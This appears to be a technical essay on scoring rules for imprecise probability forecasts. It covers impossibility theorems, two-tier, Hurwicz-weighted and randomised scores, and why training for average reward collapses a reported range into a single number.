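| Report | Lower part (rain, dry) | Upper part (rain, dry) | Total (rain, dry) |
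|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 50% | 0.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.36, 1.16 | 1.09, 0.49 | 1.45, 1.65 |
| 55% | 0.2025, 1.3025 | 1.2025, 0.3025 | 1.405, 1.605 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the event and honestly reports "0% to 100%" always loses 2, but would always lose only 1.5 by claiming to be sure that the chance is exactly 50%. The bottom two rows show the same pattern for a narrower range. In general, replacing a range with its midpoint lowers the loss by half the square of the range's width, whatever the outcome, so this score penalizes honesty most when the forecaster is least sure. Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up the single number and using a two-tier score that keeps the two parts separate.

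### Six conditions that conflict

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler came to a more general version of the theorem through a debate in philosophy. Jim Joyce and others hold that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is ultimately what makes a belief rational. For them, a scoring rule measures how inaccurate a belief is, and no payment is involved. Joyce also thinks that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler showed that these two views conflict, because the following six conditions cannot all hold.

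| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief can be a set of probabilities, such as a range, as well as a single number |
| Quantifiability | The inaccuracy of a belief is one number |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens |
| Continuity | Similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | If a person finds one belief acceptable, they must also accept any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens |
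| Strict immodesty | A rational person finds no belief acceptable except their own |

Continuity requires a measure of how similar two ranges are. A set of tutorial slides, Wheeler (2015), *Philosophical Foundations of Imprecise Probability*, states the condition that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler impose on this measure. If both ends of range B lie between the matching ends of A and C, then A must be at least as far from C as it is from B. The condition is mild, since almost any sensible measure of distance satisfies it.

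Strict immodesty is the philosophers' counterpart of strict propriety. Together with admissibility, it implies that no two beliefs, whether ranges or single numbers, can have the same loss if it rains. Suppose two beliefs did, and the first was at least as accurate as the second if it stayed dry. The first would then be at least as accurate whatever happened, so anyone who held the second would have to accept the first too, which strict immodesty forbids.

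A continuous score cannot give every report a different loss if it rains. A report can move from "20%" to "80%" by two routes. One passes through the single numbers in between. The other raises the upper end first, which gives "20% to 80%", and then the lower end. The rain loss has the same starting and final values on both routes, and because it cannot jump, it takes every value in between. Some range on the second route must therefore have the same rain loss as a single number on the first. With the added Brier losses, for example, "20% to 80%" and "42%" both lose about 1.68 if it rains. If it stays dry, the range again loses 1.68, but "42%" loses only 1.35.

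This proof does not assume that anyone minimises expected loss, so rejecting expected-value reasoning is not grounds for rejecting the proof. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also apply it to other ways of representing uncertainty, such as Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of support to sets of possibilities. They add that more advanced mathematics extends the result from one event to any finite number of events.

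### Would a score with jumps help?

Continuity looks like the easiest of the six conditions to give up. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider two reasons for letting a score jump. It might jump when a range shrinks to a single number, because a single number could mean much better evidence. It might also jump at extremes, for instance when someone gives zero probability to something that then happens.

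The curve argument already rules out a jump that only separates ranges from single numbers, because it assumes continuous losses only for single-number reports. The losses of ranges can be anything.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that a score that meets the other five conditions must jump somewhere within every collection of neighbouring ranges, however small, such as those that start between 40% and 40.1% and end between 70% and 70.1%. They see no principled reason for a measure of accuracy to behave like that.

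To give each range a different loss when it rains, a single score would have to pack the range's two ends into one number. One way is to alternate their digits, so that the range from 0.4000 to 0.7000 becomes 0.47000000. Every range then has its own code, but lowering the bottom end to 0.3999, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point, makes the code jump to 0.37909090. The score would still have to make each honest report the best one.

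The proof allows for infinite losses, so it does not help to score "0% to 100%" as infinitely inaccurate on the grounds that it carries no information. A heavier loss on a range also gives the people who believe it more reason to report something else.

### Scoring a range as if it were one number

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty. They point out that if Jules thinks rain is 90% likely and Jim thinks it is 90.1% likely, strict immodesty requires each to regard the other's belief as irrational. Joyce had argued that it is absurd to hold a belief that implies a different one would be more accurate, like saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this supports only the milder condition that a rational person finds their own belief acceptable, not that they must find every other belief unacceptable.

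Many scores satisfy the milder condition, including the one that gives every belief a 7. To exclude such empty scores, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add some modest requirements:

- If every number in one range is closer to the truth than every number in another, the closer range is more accurate. When a coin lands heads, for example, "75% to 100%" must do better than "25% to 50%".
- Adding worse numbers to a belief cannot make it more accurate. They call this Savage's omelet law, since a bad egg cannot improve an omelette.
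- Adding better numbers cannot make it less accurate.
- Nobody rationally holds a belief that is less accurate than some other belief whatever happens.

They then prove that any measure meeting these requirements, along with continuity and the remaining conditions, scores a range exactly as it scores one of the numbers inside it.

Suppose the measure agrees with the Brier score for single numbers, and consider a forecast of "40% to 70%" for rain. If it rains, the requirements place the range's loss between the losses of "70%" and "40%". By continuity, some number between 40% and 70% has the same loss as the range when it rains. Likewise, some number between 40% and 70% has the same loss as the range when it stays dry. These two numbers are the same.

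Suppose the range 50% to 60% loses 0.16 if it rains, as "60%" would, and 0.25 if it stays dry, as "50%" would. The single number 55% loses about 0.20 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry, so the range beats it in both outcomes, and nobody could rationally believe 55%. Suppose instead that the range loses 0.25 if it rains, as "50%" would, and 0.36 if it stays dry, as "60%" would. Then 55% beats the range in both outcomes, and nobody could rationally believe the range. Both beliefs can be rational only when the two numbers coincide.

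The theorem does not specify which number inside the range to use. The midpoint and the lower end would both satisfy the requirements. Using the midpoint gives "40% to 70%" the same losses as "55%", and "0% to 100%" the same losses as "50%". This no longer penalizes honesty, but it doesn't reward it either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what people believe. It is also useless to a developer, whose model could learn to report ranges of any width around the right midpoint.

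The tie also means that, on standard accuracy-based approaches, a person can rationally switch back and forth between a range and a single number without new evidence, as Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield observe in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They propose an approach based on educated guesses, under which a person may arbitrarily sharpen a range into a number but may never blur a number into a range.

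### Different assumptions behind similar theorems

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drew on work by Miriam Schoenfield, who reached a similar result with fewer assumptions about the measure. Her 2017 paper, *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, compares two coins. One is known to be fair. The only evidence about the other, the "mystery coin", is that its chance of heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce holds that this evidence requires the whole range, and that a single probability of 50% is irrational because it amounts to acting as if one had some reason to rule out the other chances.

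Schoenfield measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For single numbers, the measure must be continuous and must give 1 to certainty in the truth and 0 to certainty in a falsehood. The main further assumption is that no belief made up of proper probabilities is dominated, meaning that no rival belief is more accurate in one outcome and at least as accurate in the other. Schoenfield's reasoning is that a measure is bad if a rival dominates a belief that some body of evidence can require.

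Given these assumptions, every range has a single number that is at least as accurate whichever way the coin lands. By continuity, some number matches the range's accuracy for heads. If the number and the range differed in accuracy for tails, one would dominate the other. The assumptions rule that out, so the two match for tails as well. Schoenfield concludes that caring about accuracy cannot require anyone to adopt the range.

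Seidenfeld and colleagues require each single number to be strictly the best report for someone who believes it. On the plot of losses, this puts every range above the curve, where single numbers score better. Schoenfield doesn't allow single numbers to beat ranges in this way, so every range has to lie on the curve, at the same point as some single number. Either way, the score doesn't reward an honest range, because some single number scores better under the first requirement and equally well under the second.

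Singh and colleagues prove a seemingly stronger theorem, that only a constant score is even proper, but they use a more demanding definition of "proper". Under their definition, an honest report must have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's credal set. The forecaster has no decision rule to settle conflicts between those distributions.

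For a forecaster who believes "0% to 100%", this is an extreme demand. The credal set includes the possibility that rain is certain, so the honest report must have the lowest loss of all reports if it rains. The set also includes the possibility that dry weather is certain, so the report must have the lowest loss of all if it stays dry. But then a forecaster who believes 60% would do best by saying "0% to 100%" as well, unless "60%" has exactly the same losses. The same reasoning applies to every other number and range. (A small exception is possible. A score can punish reports of exactly 0% or 100% for being wrong, since someone who is certain expects never to pay.)

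By Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's definition, midpoint scoring gives people no reason to reject their own beliefs. But it fails Singh and colleagues' test. If rain is in fact certain, a forecaster who believes "0% to 100%" gets a better expected score by reporting "90%" than by reporting that range. Their theorem therefore shows less than it seems to about a forecaster who has a decision rule. It shows that a range alone gives too little guidance for any informative score to make honesty best. Singh and colleagues add the missing guidance with a randomised score that depends on how someone will use the forecast.

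A more modest aim is to find, for each consistent set of imprecise beliefs, a score under which no rival set does better. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, reports progress towards this, using scores that average two types of error. This does not conflict with the theorem that no single score suits all such beliefs, because the score can differ from one set of beliefs to another. But a developer who does not yet know what a model believes cannot choose the score to match.

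### What the theorems say about ranges

Philosophers agree on the mathematics but disagree about which assumption to reject. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb said in conversation that the result is further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. If accuracy is what matters and ranges don't improve it, a rational person doesn't need ranges.

Schoenfield concludes that either the evidence about the mystery coin does not require a range, or rationality sometimes requires more than the pursuit of accuracy would justify. Schoenfield argues that even the weaker claim that ranges are permitted is a problem for anyone who grounds all of rationality in accuracy and also thinks that people should match their beliefs to known chances.

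Joyce rejects quantifiability, holding that a belief's inaccuracy is a single number only if the belief is too. If a person believes that the chance of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3, their inaccuracy under the Brier score is a range from about 0.11 to 0.44, whichever way the coin lands. The belief "50%" has an inaccuracy of 0.25, which falls inside that range, so neither belief counts as more accurate.

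Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that this argument, if it works, also undermines scores for precise beliefs. Suppose Jim is confident that Seattle is rainy and that Munich is in northern Germany. He is right about Seattle and wrong about Munich, and giving him one overall score requires deciding how much each question matters. If indeterminacy rules out a single score for ranges, it should also rule one out for precise beliefs, and many of the arguments for accuracy-based norms would fail too. Schoenfield adds that giving up numerical scores does not save the requirement to adopt a range for the mystery coin.

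Joyce's position remains open as a theory of belief, but it offers little to someone designing a reward, because a training algorithm needs one number for each output. Any fixed rule for turning the range of inaccuracies into a number, such as taking its middle or worst value, produces a real-valued score, so the theorem applies to it.

Even if accuracy can favour ranges, whether it does depends on choices that the theorems leave open. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out that a range's accuracy can be measured in several ways and paired with several decision rules, and that only some combinations favour ranges over single numbers.

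Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think the defence of ranges should not rest on accuracy. In their example, a historian named Alison knows that Chester Arthur, a nineteenth-century American president, wore mutton chops. Bill believes it too, but only because he thinks every president of that century wore them. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, though Alison's evidence is far better. One could object that Alison's beliefs as a whole are more accurate than Bill's. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this would save the link between accuracy and evidence only if the strength of someone's evidence depended solely on what they believe and whether it is true.

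If the width of a range reflects the quality of the evidence, beliefs of different widths can be equally accurate, as the representation theorem implies. This seems the most natural reading of the results for anyone persuaded by the urn and mystery coin examples. There is also a fair objection to the claim that single numbers perform better on average. An average over many questions needs weights for the possible answers, and choosing precise weights assumes the kind of belief under dispute. But this objection doesn't apply to the curve argument, which needs no weights because the single number scores better in both outcomes.

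Appealing to evidence doesn't solve the developer's problem either. A reward based on outcomes depends only on what the model reports and what happens. This property, called extensionality, is one that all sides of this debate accept for measures of accuracy. Two models that both say "50%" on the same day get the same reward, even if one studied years of weather records and the other studied nothing.

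## Does it help to say in advance how the range will be used?

A range of probabilities leaves some choices open, including what to report. Some proposals address this by fixing the rule the forecaster uses to choose a report. Others add a decision-maker who says in advance how they will act on the forecast. Most of the examples below use a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%.

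### Comparing one end at a time

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no single continuous score can reward honest ranges, but they also found a two-part score that does. Its parts are the two losses that failed when added together: a Brier score for the lower end, plus 1 if it stays dry, and a Brier score for the upper end, plus 1 if it rains. For a lower end r, an upper end y and a chance of rain P, the expected losses are:

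lower part: 1 + r² − 2rP

upper part: y² + 2P(1 − y)

Suppose the forecaster follows the worst-case rule. The expected loss from the lower part falls as the chance of rain rises, so its worst case is P = 0.4. The loss there is 1 + r² − 0.8r, which is smallest at r = 0.4. The worst case for the upper part is P = 0.7, where the expected loss is y² + 1.4(1 − y), which is smallest at y = 0.7. Each part, taken alone, therefore rewards honestly reporting its end of the range.

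Without the extra 1 in each part, each would be a plain Brier score, and a worst-case forecaster with this belief would report 50%. That report loses 0.25 whatever the weather, and every other report has a higher worst expected loss. Adding 1 to the lower part's loss on dry days makes dry weather the worse outcome for every report, so the least favourable probability is always the lowest one in the range.

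Adding the two parts gives an expected total loss of 1 + r² + y² + 2P(1 − r − y), where P is the same in both parts. The honest report has a worst-case expected loss of 1.57. Reporting "50%" has an expected loss of 1.5 at every P, and every other report has a higher worst case.

Unequal weights don't help. Suppose we multiply the upper part by 0.01 before adding it. The least favourable probability for the total is then 40%, and the best upper end against that probability is also 40%, so the forecaster reports "40%". As the weight on the upper part grows, the best report rises from 40% to 70%, but it is always a single number.

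Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the parts separate. Their two-tier score compares reports by the lower part in the first round and uses the upper part in the second round only to break ties. All reports with a lower end of 40% tie in the first round, and the second round selects 70% as the upper end. Reversing the rounds gives the same result. A forecast of several events needs two rounds for each event.

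The drawback is that the score is no longer a single number. No improvement in the upper part can make up for even the slightest worsening in the lower part, so "40% to 100%" ranks above "40.1% to 70%". A person could follow such a ranking, but Konek points out that standard software for training neural networks has to calculate how a small change in the forecast changes the loss, which requires the loss to be a single number that varies smoothly with the forecast.

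The score also works only for some decision rules. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove their result for the worst-case rule, and for a rule that first keeps only the reports that are best under at least one probability in the range and then applies the worst case to those. A forecaster who judges everything by the middle of the range, 55%, would report 55% for both ends.

### Choosing a weight between best and worst

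*IP Scoring Rules* (Konek, 2019) keeps the score a single number ("IP" stands for imprecise probability). Following what is known as the Hurwicz criterion, the score is a weighted average of the losses of the most and least accurate numbers in the range, with a weight α on the most accurate one. If it rains, these numbers are 70% and 40% for the range "40% to 70%", with Brier losses of 0.09 and 0.36. A higher α puts more emphasis on keeping accurate numbers in the range and less on keeping inaccurate ones out.

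The choice of α determines which ranges are worth reporting. At α = 0.7, the report "50%" loses 0.25 whether or not it rains, while "30% to 70%" loses 0.21. A forecaster who is sure that the chance is exactly 50% therefore does better by claiming to be unsure. The range "40% to 70%" loses 0.171 if it rains and 0.259 if it stays dry, slightly more in both cases than "35.5% to 75%", which loses 0.169 and 0.257. At α = 0.5 or below, for every range there is a single number that loses less in both outcomes.

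Konek shows that each range avoids this outcome at exactly one weight, which is about 0.65 for "40% to 70%". But many other ranges also avoid it at that weight, and the score does not make the honest one best.

Suppose a forecaster has a single probability for rain, expressed as odds. Under this score, their best report is a range whose upper end has odds α/(1 − α) times as high as the odds they believe, and whose lower end has odds lower by the same factor. At α = 0.7 the factor is 7/3, so a belief of 50%, or even odds, becomes "30% to 70%". The developer's choice of α therefore sets the width of the range around the forecaster's single number.

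At the weight that suits "40% to 70%", a forecaster who is sure the chance is 55% reports almost exactly that range, and so does one who believes the whole range and judges by its middle. One who believes the whole range but follows the worst-case rule reports about "35% to 65%".

Konek proposes fitting the score to each forecaster, using other methods to find out what they are like, and points out that ordinary scores need this too. Suppose someone has £3 and values money as the logarithm of their wealth, so each extra pound matters less the more they have. They give three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. If their Brier score is deducted from their money, they will report 13.6%, 24.3% and 62.1%. But correcting for someone's attitude to money requires facts about money, whereas choosing α requires knowing how wide their belief is, which is much of what the developer wanted to learn.

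Konek built these scores mainly to defend imprecise beliefs, not to elicit them. On this view, two people can respond to the same evidence with "50%" and "30% to 70%" because they weigh the risk of error differently. The impossibility theorems are then not a problem for the view, because a score that reflects one attitude to error should favour the ranges that suit that attitude.

In the later paper, Konek adds that some dishonest reports are useful. A forecaster who is too afraid of error may give ranges too wide to act on, and a score that pushes them to report narrower ranges may get more information from them. Public health officials might want a score that pushes forecasters toward wider ranges. Both aims are sensible for someone who needs usable forecasts, but they require choosing how far reports should depart from beliefs.

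### Scoring the decision that follows

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that earlier attempts left out a decision that depends on the forecast and a description of where the data come from. In their scheme, the user of a forecast has a list of options with known losses and chooses one by applying the worst-case rule to the reported range. The forecaster's score is the loss that the chosen option actually produces.

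The farmer can cover the hay for 6.5 or risk losing 10 if it rains. If the forecaster reports "40% to 70%", the farmer covers it, and the forecaster gets a loss of 6.5.

Fröhlich and Williamson use an imprecise description of the data, which they call a data model. In their main version, the chance of rain varies from day to day within a set, like a coin whose bias changes with each toss. They judge a forecast by its worst expected loss across that set, and prove that no fixed report does better than reporting the set itself.

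But other reports can do equally well. "70%" and "0% to 100%" also lead the farmer to cover the hay, at the same cost. More generally, Fröhlich and Williamson look for the hardest probability in the set, the one with the highest expected loss even for a user who knows it. If that probability makes one option clearly best, reporting it alone scores as well as reporting the set. When the user's loss is the Brier score, the hardest probability between 40% and 70% is 50%, which also scored best when we added the two parts of the two-tier score.

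They also prove that with three or more options, a range can be more useful than any single number. Suppose the farmer must choose between a crop that loses 10 in a wet year, a crop that loses 10 in a dry year, and a hardy crop that always loses 5.5. At any single probability, one of the first two crops has an expected loss of 5 or less, so the farmer would never plant the hardy crop. If the probability of a wet year is given as 40% to 70%, the crops' worst expected losses are 7, 6 and 5.5, so the farmer plants the hardy crop.

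But the farmer would also plant the hardy crop after any report that starts below 45% and ends above 55%, including "0% to 100%". Testing a forecaster on one decision therefore rewards only as much honesty as that decision requires. Fröhlich and Williamson show that for every false report, the true set does strictly better in at least one decision. This suggests testing forecasters on many decisions at once, but then each decision needs its own worst case. If the developer simply adds up the losses, one probability again has to serve for all of them, as it did for the two ends of the range.

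There is another drawback for anyone who wants ranges to express ignorance. In the urn with seven balls of unknown colour, the chance of drawing red has one fixed value, which the onlooker doesn't know. Under the definition Fröhlich and Williamson use, the best forecast in such a case is the true single probability. They conjecture that the impossibility theorems arose because earlier authors tried to score ignorance of a fixed probability. Their own score rewards a forecaster for describing real variation, so it does not reward the onlooker for admitting ignorance of what is in the urn.

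### When the best score goes with false confidence

Fröhlich and Williamson also ask whether users can trust the losses that a forecast implies. They imagine the forecaster as an insurer who charges the user a premium equal to the worst expected loss under the reported range, then pays the user's actual loss. They call the forecast calibrated if the premiums just cover the losses in the worst case that the data model allows. The best-scoring forecast is calibrated when there is one true distribution, but it may not be when there is a set of them.

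For example, suppose a forecaster serves two towns but cannot tell which one a request comes from, and sees only whether the air pressure is high or low. The user announces "rain" or "dry" and loses 1 point if wrong.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with high pressure | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of rain at high pressure | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of rain at low pressure | 40% | 40% |
| Days on which "dry" is wrong | 34% | 31% |

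Announcing "dry" is always best, and the worst case is town A. A forecaster can get the best possible score by treating every request as coming from town A, which means reporting 10% at high pressure and 40% at low pressure. In town B, those reports imply that the user will be wrong on 13% of days. The true figure is 31%, so an insurer who set premiums using the 13% figure would go bankrupt.

The range "10% to 30%" for high-pressure days leads to the same announcements and the same score, and premiums based on it cover the losses in both towns. So the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the range, although a user deciding how much money to set aside would badly want it.

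Fröhlich and Williamson found a similar pattern in survey data from the US Census Bureau. They predicted whether people had jobs, treating the 50 states as the set of distributions. They built their range forecast from the predictions of 50 simple models, one fitted to each state, and compared it with single models, some of them trained to do well in whichever state was worst.

In one decision, the loss was 0.3 for wrongly predicting a job and 0.7 for wrongly predicting no job. On new data, the ranges had a worst-state loss of 0.127, compared with 0.105 for the single model trained for that decision. But the loss estimates from the ranges were almost never too low, while those from some of the single models were far too low.

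The single models also did worse when the decision changed. When the penalty was 0.9 for wrongly predicting that someone had a job and 0.1 for the opposite error, the model trained with those penalties had a worst-state loss of 0.058, while the model trained with the reverse penalties had a loss of 0.078. Fröhlich and Williamson offer these experiments as illustrations, with deliberately simple models, and don't claim the pattern is universal. Still, the results suggest that ranges are useful when nobody knows in advance which decision the forecast will be used for.

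### Announcing a rule and sharing the payoff

Singh and colleagues object that the worst-case rule is only one way to act on a range. In their scheme, the decision-maker chooses a rule from a broad class, such as averaging over the range or taking its worst case, and announces it before the forecaster reports. The forecaster then receives a share of the decision-maker's payoff, and possibly a fixed fee.

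This makes the score proper. If the forecaster applies the announced rule to their own belief, an honest report leads the decision-maker to the option the forecaster ranks first, so a false report cannot lead to one they rank higher.

Saying in advance how the range will be used does not make the score strictly proper, because different reports can still lead to the same choice. Suppose the decision-maker chooses a number between 0 and 1, and their loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If they announce that they will act on the middle of the range, then "40% to 70%", "50% to 60%" and "55%" all lead them to choose 0.55. If they announce the worst-case rule, every report that includes 50% leads them to choose 0.5, whether it is "50%" or "0% to 100%".

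Singh and colleagues prove that this happens with every announced rule that respects unanimity, which means the rule never ranks one option above another that is better under every probability in the set. The rule reduces the set to one choice, and different sets can lead to the same choice.

Their solution is to keep the forecaster from knowing which rule will be used. The decision-maker announces the possible rules and their probabilities, then draws one only after receiving the report. In the simplest version, each rule picks a point some fraction of the way from the lower end of the range to the upper end, and every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A draw of 0 means acting on the lower end, 0.5 on the middle, and 1 on the upper end.

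With the squared loss, the mathematics is short. Suppose the report misstates the lower end by d₁ and the upper end by d₂. At a drawn fraction t, the decision-maker's number is off by (1 − t)d₁ + td₂ from the number that the forecaster would choose at that fraction. Squaring this error and averaging over all values of t gives the average cost of misreporting:

(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²) / 3

This loss is zero only when both errors are zero, so the honest range is the only best report. Reporting "55%" has errors of 0.15 and −0.15 and gives a loss of 0.0075. Reporting "0% to 100%" gives a loss of about 0.043. Singh and colleagues also found, in a simulation with a belief of 40% to 60%, that the true range was the only best report under the random draw. Under a fixed midpoint rule, the forecaster could report "50%" with no loss.

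The random draw works only if the decision has enough options for each probability to have its own best one. For example, a farmer may only be able to cover the hay, sell it or leave it out, and covering it may be worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 65%. Reports of "40% to 60%" and "50% to 60%" then both lead to leaving the hay out at every draw, so they earn the same reward.

### Whose probability decides?

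The calculation above assumes that the probability of rain used to measure the decision-maker's error depends on the draw. The forecaster evaluates the result as if the chance of rain were 40% when the draw picks the lower end and 70% when it picks the upper end. Singh and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the forecaster's expected payoff, which applies each rule to the forecaster's own set of beliefs before averaging over the rules.

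But the draw is independent of the weather, so a forecaster could equally well average over the draws first to find each report's average penalty if it rains and if it stays dry. The table shows both calculations for a belief of 40% to 70%.

| Report | Average loss, applying each drawn rule to one's own range | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | 0.2400 | 0.2100 | 0.3100 |
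| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.2833 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |

The honest range ranks first in the second column. But in the last two columns, "55%" has a lower average loss than the honest range, whether or not it rains. In general, a range's average loss over the draws is the Brier score of its midpoint plus a penalty of one twelfth of its width squared. That average is a single continuous score, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

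A forecaster who takes the averages first has no reason to report the honest range, whatever they believe about rain and however cautious they are. Someone who judges by the middle of the range would report 55%, and someone who follows the worst-case rule would report 50%.

Singh and colleagues might reply that a forecaster with an imprecise belief has no rule of their own, and so has good reason to borrow the decision-maker's. That is plausible for a consultant who has agreed to judge each case by the client's standards. But the consultant doesn't need a rule to compare "40% to 70%" with "55%", because the single number has the lower average loss in either weather. The consultant must ignore those averages to prefer the honest range. The incentive therefore comes partly from the payment and partly from an instruction about how to think about the payment, and the decision-maker cannot check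 whether the forecaster follows that instruction.

The assumption is more natural if the range comes from a group. Singh and colleagues mention that an imprecise forecast can be the collective report of several forecasters who disagree. Suppose one panel member believes 40% and another believes 70%, and each is paid only when the draw picks their end of the range. Each then has a reason to report their end honestly. But a decision-maker who can pay the members separately could give each an ordinary Brier score and take the range from their two answers.

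The two-tier score and the random draw both work because the forecaster can use different probabilities for different parts of the score. The forecaster judges the lower end by 40% and the upper end by 70% under the two-tier score, and uses a different probability for each draw under the random draw. Both methods fail if the forecaster adds up the losses and judges the total. Whether losses are judged separately or together matters in machine learning because ordinary training adjusts a model according to its average reward. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

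## What happens to a range of probabilities when a model is trained for average reward?

Ordinary training adjusts a model to increase its average reward over the outcomes that occur. That average weights each outcome by how often it happens, so it can't apply different probabilities to different parts of a score, as the two-tier score and the random draw require.

### How averaging turns a range into one number

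Suppose a model forecasts rain from a few measurements, and thousands of its training days have identical measurements. On half of those days the chance of rain was 40% and on the other half it was 70%, but nothing in the model's input distinguishes them. It rained on 55% of the days. The model gives the same report for all of them, so the average loss from a report is

0.55 × (its loss if it rains) + 0.45 × (its loss if it stays dry).

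A forecaster who was sure the chance of rain was 55% would calculate the same expected loss. The forecaster in the earlier examples had no single probability to use as a weight, but here the training data supply one.

| Score | Average loss from "40% to 70%" | Average loss from "55%" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower part of the two-tier score | 0.7200 | 0.6975 |
| Upper part of the two-tier score | 0.8200 | 0.7975 |
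| Randomised score | 0.2550 | 0.2475 |

No other report does better than "55%" on any row. Training the two ends separately, each with its own part of the two-tier score, still moves both to 0.55, whereas the worst-case rule kept them apart. The average loss is 1 + r² − 1.1r from the lower part, which is smallest at r = 0.55, and y² + 1.1(1 − y) from the upper part, which is smallest at y = 0.55.

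Some scores would still lead the model to report a range. With a weight of 0.7, Konek's score would lead it to report about "34% to 74%", but the width of that range depends on the weight and the 55% average chance of rain, not on the evidence. If a second group of days had exactly a 55% chance of rain every day, any given report would have the same average loss in both groups, so a report that is best for one would be best for the other. Training with a score that depends only on the report and a single outcome therefore cannot teach the model to give a range for the mixed group and a single number for the uniform one.

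This argument is deduced from the definition of average reward, not based on experiments. Similar arguments appear in published work. Singh and colleagues point out that someone who averages over a credal set with fixed weights makes the same choices as someone with one precise belief. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, note that a calibrated model might give a coin a 50% chance of heads because it has identified the coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish between coins with opposite biases.

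The argument describes the report that training favours in the long run, which a real model may never reach. Under the randomised score, replacing the range with a single number lowers the average loss by only 0.0075, or about 3%, so a model that had learned to give ranges from human writing might keep doing so for a long time. Under a score that treats "40% to 70%" exactly like "55%", training would neither remove the habit nor make the width of the range informative.

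A defender of imprecise beliefs could also object that 55% only describes the mix of days in the training data. If four days in five were of the drier kind after training, it would rain on 46% of days. This objection seems right, and Singh and colleagues connect imprecise forecasting with this problem of new data differing from the training data. But the average reward doesn't account for a possible change in the mix, so a developer who wants the model's report to reflect it has to add something to the training.

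The simplest way to turn a prediction into a range is to add and subtract a fixed margin. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) suggests using a small one to allow for chance when checking calibration. The margin is equally wide for the tested coin and the unseen one, so it doesn't show how much evidence there is for either.

### Training against the worst environment

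Suppose the developer knows that the training days came from two regions, and that it rained on 40% of such days in one and 70% in the other. Machine-learning researchers call data sources like these "environments". The developer can calculate the average loss in each environment, rather than over all the days, and train the model to reduce whichever is larger. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) lists training against the worst distribution in a set as one of the two main uses of credal sets in machine learning. Fröhlich and Williamson link their scores to the version of this training that uses separate groups of data.

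The two-tier score now works as intended. For any report, the lower part's average loss is larger in the drier region and the upper part's is larger in the wetter region. A model with a separately trained output for each end would therefore report "40% to 70%", like a forecaster who follows the worst-case rule.

This works only if the developer finds the worst environment separately for each kind of question. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of day.

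| Kind of day | Chance of rain in region A | Chance of rain in region B | Honest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud | 40% | 70% | 40% to 70% |
| High cloud | 60% | 30% | 30% to 60% |

Region A is drier than region B on low-cloud days and wetter on high-cloud days. If the developer averages over both kinds of day before comparing the regions, the honest lower ends of 40% and 30% have an average loss of 0.785 in region A and 0.755 in region B. Reporting 50% for both kinds of day does better, with an average loss of 0.75 in each region. The upper ends give the same figures, so the model would report 50% every day instead of a range. Standard methods compare whole environments in this way, so the problem is likely to be common.

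Finding the worst environment for each kind of question requires enough data to estimate how often it rains in each environment. A developer with that much data could instead train an ordinary predictor for each environment, using the Brier score, and report the lowest and highest answers. Singh and colleagues describe a related method from their earlier work, which trains a portfolio of predictors in advance for users who may want to plan for the average case or the worst case.

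Either way, the range shows how much the frequency varies across the environments the developer chose to separate. This fits Fröhlich and Williamson's view of imprecision as real variation. It is much less useful to the onlooker at the urn, who had too little evidence about a single fixed chance. If there is only one environment, the range is a single number, however few days the data contain. Chance alone produces a range when there are many small environments. For example, if 20 environments had 100 days each, all with a 55% chance of rain, their frequencies would typically run from about 46% to 64%.

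### Disagreement among several models

A developer who has no natural way to divide the data can train several models on all of it and report the spread of their answers. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) did this in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* with three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they trained five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. The adapters differed in size, learning rate and the random sample of data they were trained on.

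The lowest and highest of the five probabilities for an answer form its range. The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability for that answer is above the highest probability for every other answer. For example, if the adapters give answer A probabilities between 45% and 80% and answer B probabilities between 15% and 50%, the system returns both. Averaging the adapters' probabilities would hide the difference between five adapters that disagree sharply and five that all give the same hedged answer.

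On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. Manchingal and colleagues also grouped answers by confidence and found that accuracy fell inside the group's range in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were among the most confident answers, where the adapters agreed slightly too much. In a test with questions about a text passage, swapping in the wrong passage reduced the share of questions that one model answered from 47.6% to 3.6%.

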